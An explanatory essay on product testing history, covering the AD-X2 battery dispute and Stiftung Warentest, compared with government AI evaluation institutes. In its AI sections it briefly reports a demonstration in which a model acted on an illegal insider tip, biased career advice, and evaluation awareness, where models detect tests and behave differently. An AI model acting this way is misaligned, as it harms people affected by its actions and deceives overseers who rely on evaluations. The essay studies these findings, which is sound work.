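# What consumer product testing suggests about government evaluation of AI behaviour

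## Product testing, and the institutes that now test AI models

Product testing is the measurement of commercial goods by someone other than their maker. Government laboratories have done it for about a century, mostly to check what the state buys or to help enforce the law. Independent organisations do it for shoppers. Since 2023, several governments have also set up bodies to test advanced AI models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents. Two of these bodies, in Britain and the United States, publish findings about named commercial models. They therefore face the question of what happens when a government laboratory publishes a finding about a named commercial product, which is much older than AI.

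### Ratings, minimum standards and approvals

A comparative test puts several competing products through the same method and reports the results so that readers can compare them. The test protocol is the written method, which specifies what the testers do to the product, under what conditions, and how they score the outcome. For a shirt, the protocol might set the number of washes, the water temperature and how technicians measure shrinkage. A named result is a published finding that identifies the brand, the manufacturer or the model.

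Test results that named brands in the 1930s look much like modern ones. The September 1938 issue from the American testing organisation Consumers Union (1938) covered 52 models of men's shirts and more than 50 brands of shampoo. Its ratings, which included "Best Buy", "Also Acceptable" and "Not Acceptable", combined quality with price, so an "Also Acceptable" product could be better made than a "Best Buy". A different scoring rule could have produced a different winner from the same laboratory measurements.

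Ratings like these have no legal force, so a shop can go on selling a shampoo rated "Not Acceptable". A legal minimum standard keeps products that fall below it off the market, but, as the economists Dranove and Jin point out in *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (2010), it does not distinguish among the products that meet it. An approval is a statement by an authority that a product is fit for use, and sellers like to quote approvals in advertisements.

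Government laboratories have generally tried to avoid approving products. The US National Bureau of Standards, now the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), stated in its reports on building materials that it "does not 'approve' any particular material or method of construction". But *Testing Can Be Troublesome*, a chapter of the agency's history, describes how every way of publishing results could still cause a dispute. If the Bureau named a product that failed, the manufacturer could complain of unfair treatment and question the results. If it approved a product, competitors could complain. If it condemned a whole class of products without naming any manufacturer, each one could say that its own product was different.

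### Chase, Schlink and the first consumer testers

Withholding test results also drew criticism. In the 1920s the Bureau tested goods for government buyers. It gave the public general pamphlets on subjects such as antifreeze, light bulbs and the care of tyres, but not its results by brand. Frederick Schlink, an engineer who had been technical assistant to the Bureau's director, thought this indefensible. He and the writer Stuart Chase attacked the policy in a series of magazine articles and then in a best-selling book, *Your Money's Worth* (1927).

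The campaigners based their case on an estimate recorded in NIST's *The Time of the Great Depression*. The Bureau cost about $2 million a year, and they reckoned that its product testing saved the government more than $100 million. They estimated that the same work would save the public at least $1 billion a year if the Bureau released its results in a form that shoppers could use. The $1 billion figure is open to doubt, because a government department buys in bulk to a written specification and can turn away a delivery that fails, which a household cannot do. But the complaint stands without that figure, because taxpayers had paid for the tests and could not see which brands did well.

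The Bureau answered that releasing results on competing products by name would "promote commercial injustice". Chase and Schlink replied that a publicly funded agency could not use that argument. NIST also reports a practical objection, drawn from a 1964 interview with F. B. Silsbee of the Bureau, that a government laboratory for all consumer goods would be impossibly large and controversial. Dangers to health might justify such an effort, but the risk of buyers wasting money did not.

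Chase and Schlink wanted the public to press Congress for the results. Congress investigated the government's laboratories and factories in 1932, but it did so on behalf of businesses that thought the government was competing with them, and it ignored the consumers' complaint. Private organisations gave consumers test results instead. According to the archival directory SNAC, a Consumers' Club formed in New York in 1927 became Consumers' Research in 1929, which tested products and sent the ratings to subscribers. In 1936, staff who had tried and failed to form a labour union there left to found Consumers Union, whose magazine is now *Consumer Reports*. Its first issue rated milk, breakfast cereals, soap and stockings. By 1965, more than 900,000 people were paying for the organisation's advice (Kaplan, 1965).

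The idea of a government programme persisted, and around 1980 the Department of Commerce considered publishing performance information on consumer products. One question the National Bureau of Standards set out to answer was whether industry would accept this.

### The economics of publishing quality

Buyers cannot judge many products before they pay, and cannot judge some of them even afterwards. A driver whose brakes wear out early rarely knows whether the car or the driving was at fault. A laboratory can answer such a question once and share the answer with millions of readers, so the cost per reader is tiny.

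Economists have an argument, called unravelling, that implies independent testing is unnecessary. The seller of the best product reveals its quality to stand out. Buyers then assume that every silent seller is worse, so the second-best seller has a reason to disclose too, and then the third, until only the worst stays silent. The argument depends on strong assumptions: disclosure costs nothing, sellers know their own quality, quality runs along a single scale, and buyers draw the right conclusion from silence. Real markets often don't meet these assumptions. Dranove and Jin note that restaurants did not usually post their hygiene reports until the law required it.

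Publication can change what sellers do. After a 1996 law required American water suppliers to disclose contaminant levels, larger utilities in Massachusetts had to mail the figures to their customers. Those utilities cut their total violations by 30 to 44 percent and more severe health violations by 40 to 57 percent.

The known weakness of product testing is that sellers improve what the tester measures and may neglect everything else. The American government collected data on many aspects of nursing home care but published only some of it, so researchers could compare published and unpublished measures. The economist Lu, whose work Dranove and Jin review, found that after the ratings began, care got worse on the unpublished measures and improved on the published ones by an amount too small to distinguish from chance. There was no sign that the homes were putting more resources into care.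 They seem to have moved effort from the unpublished measures to the published ones.

In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates from heart surgery, adjusted imperfectly for how ill the patients were. A surgeon could improve the figure by operating better or by turning away the sickest people. Researchers found that hospitals did select their patients, and that sicker patients had worse outcomes as a result. A manufacturer designs to the test when it changes a product so that it scores better without a matching gain in ordinary use. An AI developer can do this fairly easily if it knows the questions, since it can train a model on them.

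Researchers disagree about how much of any improvement comes from publication alone. A study by Hanushek and Raymond, also in the review, compared school performance across 42 US states. Test scores rose where the law attached consequences to poor results, while publishing school report cards had no effect. Buyers can also be slow to react. Published ratings of health plans led only 0.7 percent of retired federal employees to choose a different plan. Dranove and Jin found no consensus on whether the benefits of disclosure outweigh the costs. Most of their evidence comes from health care, schools and finance, so it can only suggest what to look for in AI.

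### What a state AI institute is

A state AI institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models. Britain opened the first in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. In its statement of method, the AI Safety Institute (2024) called itself an independent evaluator and said it was not a regulator. The company that develops a model decides whether to release it.

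The American institute is part of the Department of Commerce, as the Bureau of Standards was. It was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until 2026 and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its independence is in some doubt. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that the institute's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Economists usually worry about testers who take fees from the sellers they rate, as bond-rating agencies do. A government laboratory has little financial reason to favour anyone, but it may face pressure from its political superiors.

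An institute can test a model through the public service, as any customer would. If the model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its files, the institute can also run a copy on its own computers without the developer's permission. The developer can also provide a version before release, but this depends on its goodwill. Ilott and Leung, two of the British institute's leaders, named OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the companies that had worked with it in their review *Our First Year*, and counted evaluations of 16 models. The American arrangement is voluntary too. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, reported that the White House had completed a testing framework in August. The government had still not published it the following month, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

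The objection that there are too many products to test is weaker for AI models than it was for consumer goods, because only a few companies make the most advanced models and a laboratory can test a good share of them. Even so, the AI Safety Institute said in 2024 that it could not test every release. It chose models by their likely danger, which it judged partly from the computing power used to train them and how widely available they would be.

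The British institute's publication policy resembles the one Chase and Schlink described. The institute exists to inform governments, and it planned to publish only some of its results, withholding proprietary and sensitive material and anything that touched national security. Some of that caution is easy to defend, since a detailed account of how a model helps make a chemical weapon could itself be dangerous. The institute also keeps its methods confidential so that nobody can manipulate the tests. This makes it harder to design a model to the test, but it also means outsiders cannot check the work. Like the old Bureau, the institute refuses to approve anything, and Ilott and Leung wrote that its tests are not "government safety certificates".

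### Capability and behaviour

Institutes report two kinds of results that readers easily confuse. A capability evaluation measures what a model can do when testers help it perform at its best. A behavioural finding describes what a model tends to do, such as cheating on a task, refusing a request or going beyond its instructions.

In a capability evaluation, testers try hard to get a high score from the model. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes methods that include rewording the instructions, giving the model extra training, connecting it to software tools and getting round its safeguards (trained refusals and filters meant to block harmful use). A success shows that the model has the ability, but a failure is harder to interpret, because someone with more time or skill might have got more out of the same model. In one early capability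 evaluation, the share of 101 microbiology questions that language models answered correctly rose from about 5 percent in 2021 to 60 percent in 2023.

Tests of behaviour need a different design because they must measure how often a model does something under stated conditions. The AI Safety Institute asked a language model to give career advice to a teenager interested in French and history. The model recommended becoming a diplomat 93 percent of the time when the profile described affluent parents, and 13 percent of the time when it described less affluent parents. In a demonstration by Apollo Research, a partner of the institute, a model managing a simulated share portfolio received an illegal insider tip while under pressure to save the company. It bought the stock 70 percent of the time. The institute warned that nobody could infer from this single example how often models behave this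 way in real use.

These results are percentages because a language model normally chooses its words partly by chance, so the same request can produce a different answer each time. To see why the number of runs matters, suppose that Model A breaks a rule in 5 percent of runs and Model B in 15 percent, and that a laboratory runs each model ten times.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True rate of rule-breaking | 5% | 15% |
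| Chance of seeing no breach in 10 runs | 60% | 20% |
| Usual range of the measured rate in 1,000 runs | 3.6% to 6.4% | 12.8% to 17.2% |

With ten runs each, the laboratory would find a tie about a quarter of the time, and about one time in nine it would rank the worse model above the better one. With a thousand runs each, it would be very unlikely to get the order wrong. A manufacturer would be right to object to a result based on ten runs.

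Repeating a test reduces only the error due to chance. If the scenario is unlike anything ordinary users do, even a thousand runs will precisely measure the wrong thing. Repetition also doesn't help with test recognition (usually called evaluation awareness in AI), in which a product detects the test and behaves differently during it.

### Four questions for every case

Anyone who wants to compare a battery additive with a chatbot needs the same four facts about each.

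1. **Who chose the test protocol?** Whoever writes the method largely decides which products look good. It need not be the government. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) described a test of chemistry risks that a private company, Scale AI, published through a partnership with the American institute.

2. **How did the tester obtain the product?** A tester who buys from a shop gets what customers get. A manufacturer that supplies the sample can pick a good one, and may be able to refuse next time.

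3. **What did the tester publish, and who could stop it?** The answer covers formal vetoes, court orders and pressure from ministers. It also covers prior notice, which means showing the manufacturer the method or the result before publication so that it can object. Prior notice can catch a tester's mistakes, and it can also give a company time to block the result.

4. **What did the manufacturer do next?** It may fix the fault, dispute the finding, sue, design to the test or do nothing. A higher score on the next round does not settle which of these happened, as the nursing homes showed, so the evidence has to include something that the original test did not measure.

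## The US Bureau of Standards and the battery additive AD-X2

The best-documented American case involves the National Bureau of Standards (now NIST, which houses the US AI institute), a government laboratory that was trying to avoid naming products. In 1950 it let another organisation announce that AD-X2, a powder for car batteries, did not work. Less than three years later, the Secretary of Commerce tried to remove the Bureau's director.

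### The rule on brand names

Besides testing goods for government buyers, the Bureau tested them for law enforcement agencies, mainly the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices misleading advertising, and the Post Office Department, which pursued mail fraud. According to NIST, this enforcement work cost about $25,000 a year, or 0.05 percent of the Bureau's budget. Each report belonged to the agency that requested it, and the Bureau would not share it without that agency's permission.

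The Bureau's general pamphlets still named no brands. Its other publications named them only if the manufacturers agreed, as they did for data on the acoustic properties of building materials. Even then, the Bureau did not let manufacturers use its name in advertisements. Lyman Briggs, then the director, still defended the rule as fair to competitors in a 1945 letter.

Briggs was writing about a waterproofing paint called Aquella. Two promoters had brought it to him in 1942, when many wartime builders needed something cheap, and he agreed to a test that any well-equipped private laboratory could have done. The staff coated four masonry walls that summer and in December rated two "excellent" and two "good". Such tests normally ran for several years, but nobody marked the report as preliminary. After more tests in May 1943, the Bureau lowered its ratings to three "good" and one "poor". The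 promoters had a copy of the early report and probably never received the later one.

In June 1944 a New York City building board printed the early report in full, despite a notice on it forbidding publication, and approved the paint. Briggs could have prevented this in January, when the board's chairman wrote to ask him about quoting the report. He objected but did not mention the worse results. Two national magazines then praised Aquella, and more than 20,000 people wrote to the Bureau. Edward Condon, the next director, sent them a letter saying that the paint was no better than its competitors. The governor of Georgia supported people who wanted to distribute the paint, and the Secretary of Commerce retracted the letter. The FTC had issued a complaint against the manufacturers in 1945, but it did not order them to stop making their claims until 1953.

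Nobody disputed the Bureau's measurements. The trouble arose because a favourable result became public despite a confidentiality notice, while the Bureau kept the unfavourable one to itself, so the manufacturer's version went uncorrected for a year.

### What AD-X2 was supposed to do

Jess Ritchie, a self-taught engineer in Oakland, California, began selling AD-X2 in 1947 through his company, Pioneers. His consultant was Merle Randall, a well-known chemist who had retired from the University of California. The Bureau's chemists found that the powder was almost entirely magnesium sulfate and sodium sulfate, the dried forms of Epsom salts and Glauber's salts. The proportions varied from lot to lot.

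A lead-acid battery has plates of lead dioxide and plates of spongy lead in dilute sulfuric acid. As the battery discharges, the material on both sets of plates turns into lead sulfate, and charging turns it back. If the battery is left discharged for a long time, the fine sulfate crystals grow into a hard mass that the acid can barely penetrate. This is called sulfation. Ritchie advertised that AD-X2 reduced the harm from sulfation and returned about 70 percent of discarded sulfated batteries to service.

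Slow charging, with some cycles of discharge, can also revive a sulfated battery. Testers therefore had to compare treated batteries with untreated ones in the same condition to find out whether the powder added anything to the effect of charging. Capacity is measured in ampere-hours, the current multiplied by the time the battery can supply it, but the result depends on how fast the tester drains the battery. A fast discharge gives a lower figure because the acid inside the plates runs out before more can seep in. For the same reason, a battery that seems dead will turn the engine again after a rest, and a motorist who has just poured in a powder will naturally credit the powder. Because no two old batteries are alike, testers also had to use many of them and analyse the results statistically.

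Few customers kept untreated batteries for comparison. The package directions, which appear in the Federal Trade Commission's *In the Matter of Pioneers, Inc., et al* (1956), were to clean the battery posts, cover the plates with water and charge at no more than 10 amperes. All of this is good maintenance. NIST's historian suggests that customers who followed the directions got good results and credited the additive. This explanation is plausible, but nobody tested it.

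The Bureau relied on laboratory tests and ran no field tests of its own during the dispute's early years. Field tests were expensive, and it was hard to give treated and untreated batteries the same use. Allen Astin, who became director after Condon, argued that a field test was worth running only once the laboratory had found some effect to look for. The historian Martin (2025) points out that the laboratory tests were much shorter than a battery's life, which weakened this argument. The Bureau had to infer years of performance from these short tests, using statistical reasoning that few outsiders could follow.

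A finding of "no effect" also applies only to the conditions of the test, so a manufacturer can always propose different ones. In 1951 the Bureau complained to a senator that for 25 years sellers of additives had recommended a new method each time a test refuted the old one.

### From a class of products to one brand

In 1931 the Bureau had issued a leaflet, which named no brands, saying that battery additives did not charge batteries or materially improve them. The National Better Business Bureau, a business-funded organisation that campaigned for truthful advertising, based a much harsher pamphlet on it. Ritchie complained that the government had condemned his product without a trial. The Bureau had little chemical reason to expect anything new from AD-X2, but he was right that it had not tested the product. In 1948 it refused requests for a test from Randall, the Oakland Better Business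 Bureau and a California senator.

In January 1949 the Bureau's battery chief, George Vinal, tested AD-X2 on two batteries. Later that year he included it in a six-month experiment on five badly sulfated batteries, each with one untreated cell as a control. He saw no benefit. He told nobody outside the Bureau because of the rule on brand names, and when he answered a request for a test in June 1949, he wrote as if none had taken place. Ritchie could therefore keep claiming in his sales literature that the Bureau's warnings did not apply to AD-X2 because the Bureau had never tested it.

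The National Better Business Bureau, swamped with questions about this, asked for permission to contradict him. Condon gave it in July 1950, and the next month the organisation sent out 50,000 copies of a bulletin stating that the Bureau of Standards had tested AD-X2 and did not find it beneficial. The bulletin included a short dissent from Pioneers.

The National Bureau of Standards' *Report on Battery Additives* (1953) blamed the manufacturer for this publicity, saying that his claims had left the Bureau no choice but to tell the truth. That is only partly fair. Ritchie provoked the disclosure, but Condon could have limited it to a private reply to Pioneers, which Vinal had authorised that April. NIST's history describes Condon's decision as a departure from long-standing policy, but later concludes that the Bureau had followed its policy throughout.

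Naming AD-X2 helped it at first. *Newsweek* and several trade magazines ran favourable articles about a small manufacturer at odds with a large agency, and sales soared. In January 1951 the Bureau published its full results in a circular that identified the additives only by code, and it promoted the circular with a press release and technical articles. Ritchie's sales fell from $75,000 in the first quarter of that year to $40,000 in the last. The circular probably caused much of the fall, though battery manufacturers were also pressing magazines to refuse his advertisements.

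Vinal's samples had come from the Oakland Better Business Bureau, which caused a separate problem. Neither the FTC nor the Post Office could build a legal case on packets it had not supplied itself, so both had to ask for new tests.

### The test of June 1952

Ritchie's distributors wrote to their senators, and in the second half of 1951 the Bureau received letters from 28 senators and a congressman. Astin decided to let Ritchie propose the test protocol, hoping Ritchie would then have to accept the result. Astin wrote to him that if the test did not establish that the powder was useful, he would expect Ritchie to agree that its value had not been shown.

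The National Bureau of Standards described the procedure in detail:

1. The Bureau obtained 25 heavy-duty bus batteries that had stood in storage for about four years. A battery shop of Ritchie's choice took them apart. Nine had damaged plates, and Ritchie approved the other 16, which the shop rewired as 32 six-volt batteries.
2. Astin and one helper from outside the battery laboratory used a table of random numbers to choose half of the batteries and added Ritchie's powder to them in the dose he had specified. Only Astin knew which ones they were.
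3. The staff charged all the batteries for about four days, on a schedule that Ritchie had drawn up, while his observer watched.
4. They discharged 22 of the batteries and measured the energy delivered.
5. They took the other ten apart. Nine judges, including Ritchie, compared the plates without knowing which had been treated.

The judges could not tell the plates apart. The treated batteries delivered an average of 208.3 watt-hours and the untreated ones 205.9, a difference that chance could easily explain. The most precise comparison used five pairs of batteries, with one treated and one untreated in each. In these pairs, the treated batteries delivered 0.84 watt-hours less, with a standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) of 1.5. A gain of more than about 2 percent in that test is therefore unlikely, and a gain of that size is far too small to revive a dead battery.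 At 300 amperes, roughly the current needed to start an engine, the treated batteries did slightly worse, by a margin too large to attribute to chance.

Ritchie rejected the result. His original protocol required the staff to remove some acid and add water whenever the electrolyte rose above a certain density. The powder raised the density, so the Bureau reasonably objected that this rule might apply only to the treated batteries and spoil the comparison. Astin believed he and Ritchie had agreed on a higher limit, with any adjustment made to all the batteries on a charging line. But they had only discussed the change in conversation and signed nothing, and Ritchie now said he had never agreed to it and called it "ruinous".

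### What MIT found

Ritchie's strongest ally in Washington was Blake O'Connor, a staff member of the Senate Select Committee on Small Business. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) ran its own tests at O'Connor's request, under Harold Weber, a professor of chemical engineering. The Bureau declined an invitation to take part because it thought Ritchie's supporters would more readily accept a bad result if the Bureau wasn't involved.

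The MIT report, finished in December 1952, listed eight differences in the treated cells. For example, they held more charge, ran 2 to 5 degrees Fahrenheit cooler while charging, lost less liquid and gave off much smaller bubbles. In its press release, the committee presented these differences as proof that AD-X2 was valuable. It left out a comment by James Beattie, a member of the MIT team, who wrote that the powder did affect batteries but that he could not say the effect had any benefit in normal use. MIT's provost had also told O'Connor that the group had reached no conclusion about the product's commercial value.

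When the Bureau tried to repeat the work, it noticed that MIT had used very dilute acid, which is found only in a nearly flat battery. Under those conditions the Bureau could confirm one of the eight findings, the smaller bubbles, but an ordinary mixture of the two salts produced them just as well. In its full report, the Bureau also acknowledged that batteries with very dilute acid gave slightly more output at low currents, but this gain disappeared in normal operation. MIT had found something real that would not help a motorist, but the public heard only that two eminent laboratories disagreed.

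### The removal of Allen Astin

The Post Office held a fraud hearing in October 1952, which Ritchie did not attend. On 24 February 1953 it began returning his mail stamped "Fraudulent". By then a new administration had taken office, promising to help small business. Its Secretary of Commerce, Sinclair Weeks, was also a director of a company that had paid $1,300 for a replacement battery and believed AD-X2 had then revived the old one. At Weeks's request, the Postmaster General suspended the fraud order after three days.

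Weeks asked an assistant secretary, Craig Sheaffer, to investigate. Ritchie worked closely with Sheaffer, while Astin could not get a meeting with Weeks. On 4 March Sheaffer stopped the Bureau from giving the public information about battery additives. An official in the department told the Bureau to burn its copies of the 1951 circular, but the two sides agreed to lock them away instead. As far as NIST's historian could determine, nobody ever lifted the ban. The Bureau's long report of April 1953 carried a notice that only the Department of Commerce could release it, and NIST did not approve it for public release until October 2015.

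Sheaffer asked for Astin's resignation on 24 March. No earlier director of the Bureau had lost the post in this way. Schooley writes in *Allen V. Astin* that the department seemed to regard this as the ordinary turnover of agency heads under a new president, but Weeks himself tied the decision to the test results when he told the Senate committee on 31 March that the Bureau had not been objective enough, because it ignored "the play of the market place".

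Weeks made a better argument in the same testimony. The Bureau could not regulate anyone, but its findings could lead the FTC to act against a company's advertising and the Post Office to cut off its mail. If the Bureau made a mistake, a small business was unlikely to survive long enough to correct it. This is a good reason for a right of reply and an outside review. Weeks proposed a review only after he had removed the director.

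The Federation of American Scientists and the American Physical Society issued statements of protest, and nearly 400 of the Bureau's staff threatened to leave, which would have crippled its weapons research. Detlev Bronk, the president of the National Academy of Sciences, had more direct leverage because Weeks wanted the Academy to review the battery work. Bronk refused unless Astin stayed in the meantime, and Weeks agreed on 17 April, one day before the resignation was due to take effect. Distillations' *Politically Charged* (2025) attributes the retreat to an order from President Eisenhower, but no such order appears in NIST's more detailed account.

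The Senate committee held five days of hearings in June. Its chairman, Edward Thye, kept asking how hard-headed businessmen could go on buying something that did nothing. Astin answered that a fleet owner's experience would mean something if he had treated half of his batteries and given both halves the same use. He would not speculate about why customers were satisfied, since the Bureau had not studied them. Martin finds that the senators respected Astin for this restraint but did not agree with him. Senator Homer Ferguson pressed Astin on whether publishing such findings amounted to regulation. Astin conceded that people might see it as indirect regulation, but said that the Bureau was a fact-finding body.

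Weeks reinstated Astin permanently in August. In October the Academy's committee, chaired by the retired General Electric executive Zay Jeffries, called the tests "excellent" and the material "without merit", as quoted in Physics Today's *Jeffries Committee Upholds NBS* (1953). But Weeks never officially recognised that the Bureau had been right about AD-X2, according to APS News' *In AD-X2 Controversy, Allen Astin and APS Defend Federal Science* (2024).

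### The legal outcome

The government's cases against Ritchie nevertheless failed. On 20 August 1953 the Post Office cancelled its fraud order without waiting for the Jeffries committee, which reported ten weeks later. A fraud order required proof that the seller intended to deceive, and the Post Office decided that it did not have enough, given the conflicting scientific testimony and the satisfied users.

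The FTC charged Pioneers with false advertising in March 1954 and held 103 sessions of hearings. Its examiner found that the Bureau's tests were well designed, dismissed the attacks on the Bureau's fairness, and judged that the greater weight of the scientific evidence was against AD-X2, but he still ruled for Ritchie. About 45 users had testified for the product and 11 against it, and most of the 45 were plant engineers, mechanics and battery-shop operators with long experience. The examiner discounted their evidence because they had rarely kept untreated batteries for comparison, but he thought enough remained to prevent the FTC's lawyers from meeting the burden of proof. The full commission dismissed the complaint in May 1956.

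The scientific evidence before the examiner was more mixed than the Bureau's supporters tend to suggest. According to the Federal Trade Commission's summary, a commercial laboratory, the United States Testing Company, ran a controlled test for Ritchie in which it treated half of 32 batteries and reported substantial benefits. Ritchie also commissioned tests from a chemistry professor in Michigan, who found no difference in 23 batteries, and Consumers' Research, a private testing organisation, paid for another test that found none. The examiner took the MIT results to show a significant benefit in the laboratory, which was more than MIT had concluded. But his main error was to treat a large number of uncontrolled observations as offsetting controlled ones. If slow charging revives batteries, forty-five experienced people can all see batteries revive and still be wrong about the cause.

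Ritchie then advertised AD-X2 as approved by the FTC and tested by the government. The commission brought a second complaint, and in September 1960 it ordered him to stop. Congress had meanwhile allowed him to sue the government for his losses, and he claimed $2.4 million. After seeing the government's case at a pretrial conference, he asked the court to dismiss the suit. The court did so in December 1961 and barred him from bringing it again.

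A small field test eventually supported the Bureau. In July 1953, at the Jeffries committee's request, the staff treated three of six cells in the Bureau's own power supply with AD-X2 and put all six back into service. After ten and a half years, the treated cells had, on average, 3.5 percent of the capacity of the untreated ones. Six cells are too few to prove that AD-X2 ruins batteries, but the test showed no sign of the longer life that Ritchie had promised. The Bureau published the result in 1970, five years after Ritchie's death.

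### Who won, and what the Bureau gave up

NIST's historian concludes that in one sense both sides won. Ritchie kept his business and could say he had taken on the whole government, while the Bureau's laboratory was vindicated and its director was in a stronger position than any before or since. The Bureau's victory is easier to accept. Martin calls it political and institutional, in that scientists defended their authority over a scientific agency but did not persuade the officials who decided what happened to AD-X2. It is doubtful that Ritchie won, because Distillations reports that his sales collapsed over the next few years, and he put his losses at more than $2 million.

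The verdict also leaves out the people who bought batteries. They could still buy a powder that did nothing, from a seller two agencies had failed to stop, and the Bureau could no longer send them the circular explaining why the powder was useless.

Weeks had also appointed a committee under Mervin Kelly, the president of Bell Telephone Laboratories, to review the Bureau as a whole. It recommended more basic research and the transfer of the weapons work, which moved about 2,000 people to military laboratories. For commercial products, it proposed dividing responsibility for the policy and procedures of testing between the Secretary of Commerce and the director, so that the Bureau could keep to the science. This would spare scientists from having to defend decisions about whose products to test and what to announce, but it would give those decisions to a politician, and a politician had withheld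 the results in 1953.

The Bureau tested its last battery additive in 1957, and it eventually gave up commercial product testing altogether.

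## Stiftung Warentest: founded by the German state and independent of it

The Secretary of Commerce could silence the National Bureau of Standards because the Bureau belonged to his department. West Germany's parliament instead decided in 1964 to found a consumer testing organisation outside the government, Stiftung Warentest ("product test foundation"). The foundation publishes grades for named products and services, lately including chatbots. A company that dislikes its grade can complain to the foundation or go to court, but it cannot appeal to a minister.

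### A private foundation with public money

The Federal Republic founded Stiftung Warentest, but the foundation is a body under private law, with its own statute and an executive board responsible for every decision on testing. It earns most of its income by selling two magazines, *test* and *Finanztest*, and online access to its results. It carries no advertisements, so a manufacturer cannot punish a bad grade by withdrawing them. The federal government adds a yearly grant, partly to make up for the missing advertising. After earlier cuts, the grant still ran to millions of euros in 2010, but it is a minor share of income, so the government has little leverage over the foundation. The foundation does depend on its readers, however, so its magazines have to choose subjects that people will pay to read about.

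Industry has a formal place on the organisation's advisory council, the Kuratorium, which can propose tests, ask for changes to planned tests and object to them. Consumers, suppliers and neutral experts each hold a third of the seats, so the suppliers cannot carry a vote alone.

The foundation also works with the state, but it alone evaluates the test results. Under a 2005 agreement, the Federal Institute for Risk Assessment, a government agency that studies health risks, suggests subjects for tests, and its staff advise the foundation's project leaders.

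### How a test runs

The Federation of German Industries describes the procedure in detail in BDI (2009), its guide for the experts that companies send to the foundation. The guide covers each stage at which they can influence a test.

The board first tells the advisory council what it plans to test. A 2008 change of statute cut the notice period from 24 days to 18. The foundation narrows the subject to products that people buy for the same purpose. A test of washing machines, for example, might cover only front-loading models that spin at about 1,400 revolutions a minute. It then looks at market share, price and whether shops sell the product across the country.

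For each test, the foundation appoints an expert advisory group, the Fachbeirat. Council members nominate people and the foundation chooses among them, normally taking at least one from each of the three camps. The experts receive the draft test protocol at least two weeks before they meet. They discuss how to select the products, which properties to test and how, how much weight to give each property, and what the article should explain to readers. They do not discuss which brands and models to include. Industry members should speak for their whole trade, not their employer, and must keep the plans secret until publication.

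The group only advises, but the foundation must write down its reasons if the final protocol departs seriously from the majority's view or from an official technical standard. The foundation also sends the protocol and the basis for grading to every company with a product in the test. Allen Astin and Jess Ritchie had changed their battery protocol in conversation and later disagreed about what they had agreed to. A written protocol with recorded objections makes that kind of dispute less likely.

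The foundation buys its samples anonymously in ordinary shops and has outside laboratories test them to its instructions. It is responsible for choosing suitable laboratories, and BDI expects the methods to be detailed enough for a company to repeat the test in its own laboratory.

The foundation does depend on companies' cooperation in one area. Since 2004, some of its product tests have included reports on how companies treat their workers and the environment, and its inspectors need to visit factories for these reports. A company can refuse, but the foundation then publishes the refusal as the last of six ratings. It always keeps this rating separate from the quality grade.

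Before publication, the foundation sends each supplier the main measurements for its own product, with the sample's serial number or production date if there is one. A German technical standard, DIN 66054, requires this notice so that a company can point out a faulty sample or a testing mistake in time for a recheck. The company cannot veto the result, and the foundation does not allow companies to exchange their figures.

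Some products are no longer sold by the time their test results are printed, so in 2001 the foundation introduced "continuous testing" for fast-changing goods. One advisory group serves for up to two years and the protocol stays as constant as possible, which lets the foundation keep adding new models to the same comparison. A constant protocol also gives manufacturers more time to design their products to the test.

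### How weights and downgrades decide the grade

The foundation grades each property on a scale from 0.5 to 5.5, where lower is better, as in German schools. Grades up to 1.5 are "very good", up to 2.5 "good", up to 3.5 "satisfactory", up to 4.5 "sufficient", and anything worse is "poor". The foundation then multiplies each grade by a weight and adds up the results.

But an average can hide a serious defect. A machine that works very well but injures its owner could still be rated "good". The foundation therefore uses downgrades, which override the weights when a very poor result in one area makes the whole product much less fit for use.

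Suppose that a laboratory tests two garden shredders, and that under the downgrade rule a machine with "poor" safety cannot get an overall grade better than "poor".

| | Weight | Shredder A | Shredder B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shredding | 45% | 1.6 | 2.8 |
| Handling | 25% | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| Durability | 20% | 1.8 | 2.7 |
| Safety | 10% | 5.0 | 1.8 |
| Weighted average | | 2.1 (good) | 2.7 (satisfactory) |
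| Average if shredding counts 25% and safety 30% | | 2.8 (satisfactory) | 2.5 (good) |
| Original weights with the downgrade | | 5.0 (poor) | 2.7 (satisfactory) |

For Shredder A, the first average is 0.45 × 1.6 + 0.25 × 2.0 + 0.20 × 1.8 + 0.10 × 5.0 = 2.08. Shifting 20 percentage points of weight from shredding to safety is enough to put Shredder B ahead. The downgrade has a much larger effect, moving Shredder A from "good" to the bottom of the table.

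BDI points out that the weights are partly subjective. Researchers have found that consumers weigh properties differently from the foundation and very differently from one another. The foundation still gives an overall grade because many readers and retail buyers rely on it. Readers with other priorities can look at the separate grades.

The rules on downgrades give industry less protection than the rest of the procedure. The advisory group discusses the downgrades that the foundation can foresee. If the foundation adds one later, it has to tell the group only when the change would affect most of the products in the test. It could therefore add a downgrade that ruins a single product's rating without telling the group. This freedom is practical because a laboratory may discover a danger that nobody foresaw, but the company concerned would have good reason to be suspicious.

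### The ski-binding judgment

The legal standard for Stiftung Warentest's product tests comes from a dispute about ski bindings. In November 1969 *test* published a comparison of safety bindings, which release a skier's boot in a fall. Marker, a leading German manufacturer, sued to stop the foundation from distributing the article further. BDI's *Spielraum der Industrie bei Waren- und Dienstleistungstests der Stiftung Warentest*, a 2011 legal summary, lists Marker's complaints: there were no established scientific principles for judging bindings, the foundation had tested with limited means and departed from its original protocol, and the products it chose did not represent the market.

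The Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, dismissed the case on 9 December 1975. It set four conditions for a lawful comparative test:

- **Neutrality.** The tester must not favour any of the competitors.
- **Competence.** People with the necessary expertise must carry out the test, using suitable methods and a fair procedure.
- **An honest effort to be accurate.** The court called this objectivity, and it meant the effort. The result does not have to be correct.
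- **Defensible conclusions.** The method and the conclusions must be ones that a reasonable expert could argue for. The German word is *diskutabel*.

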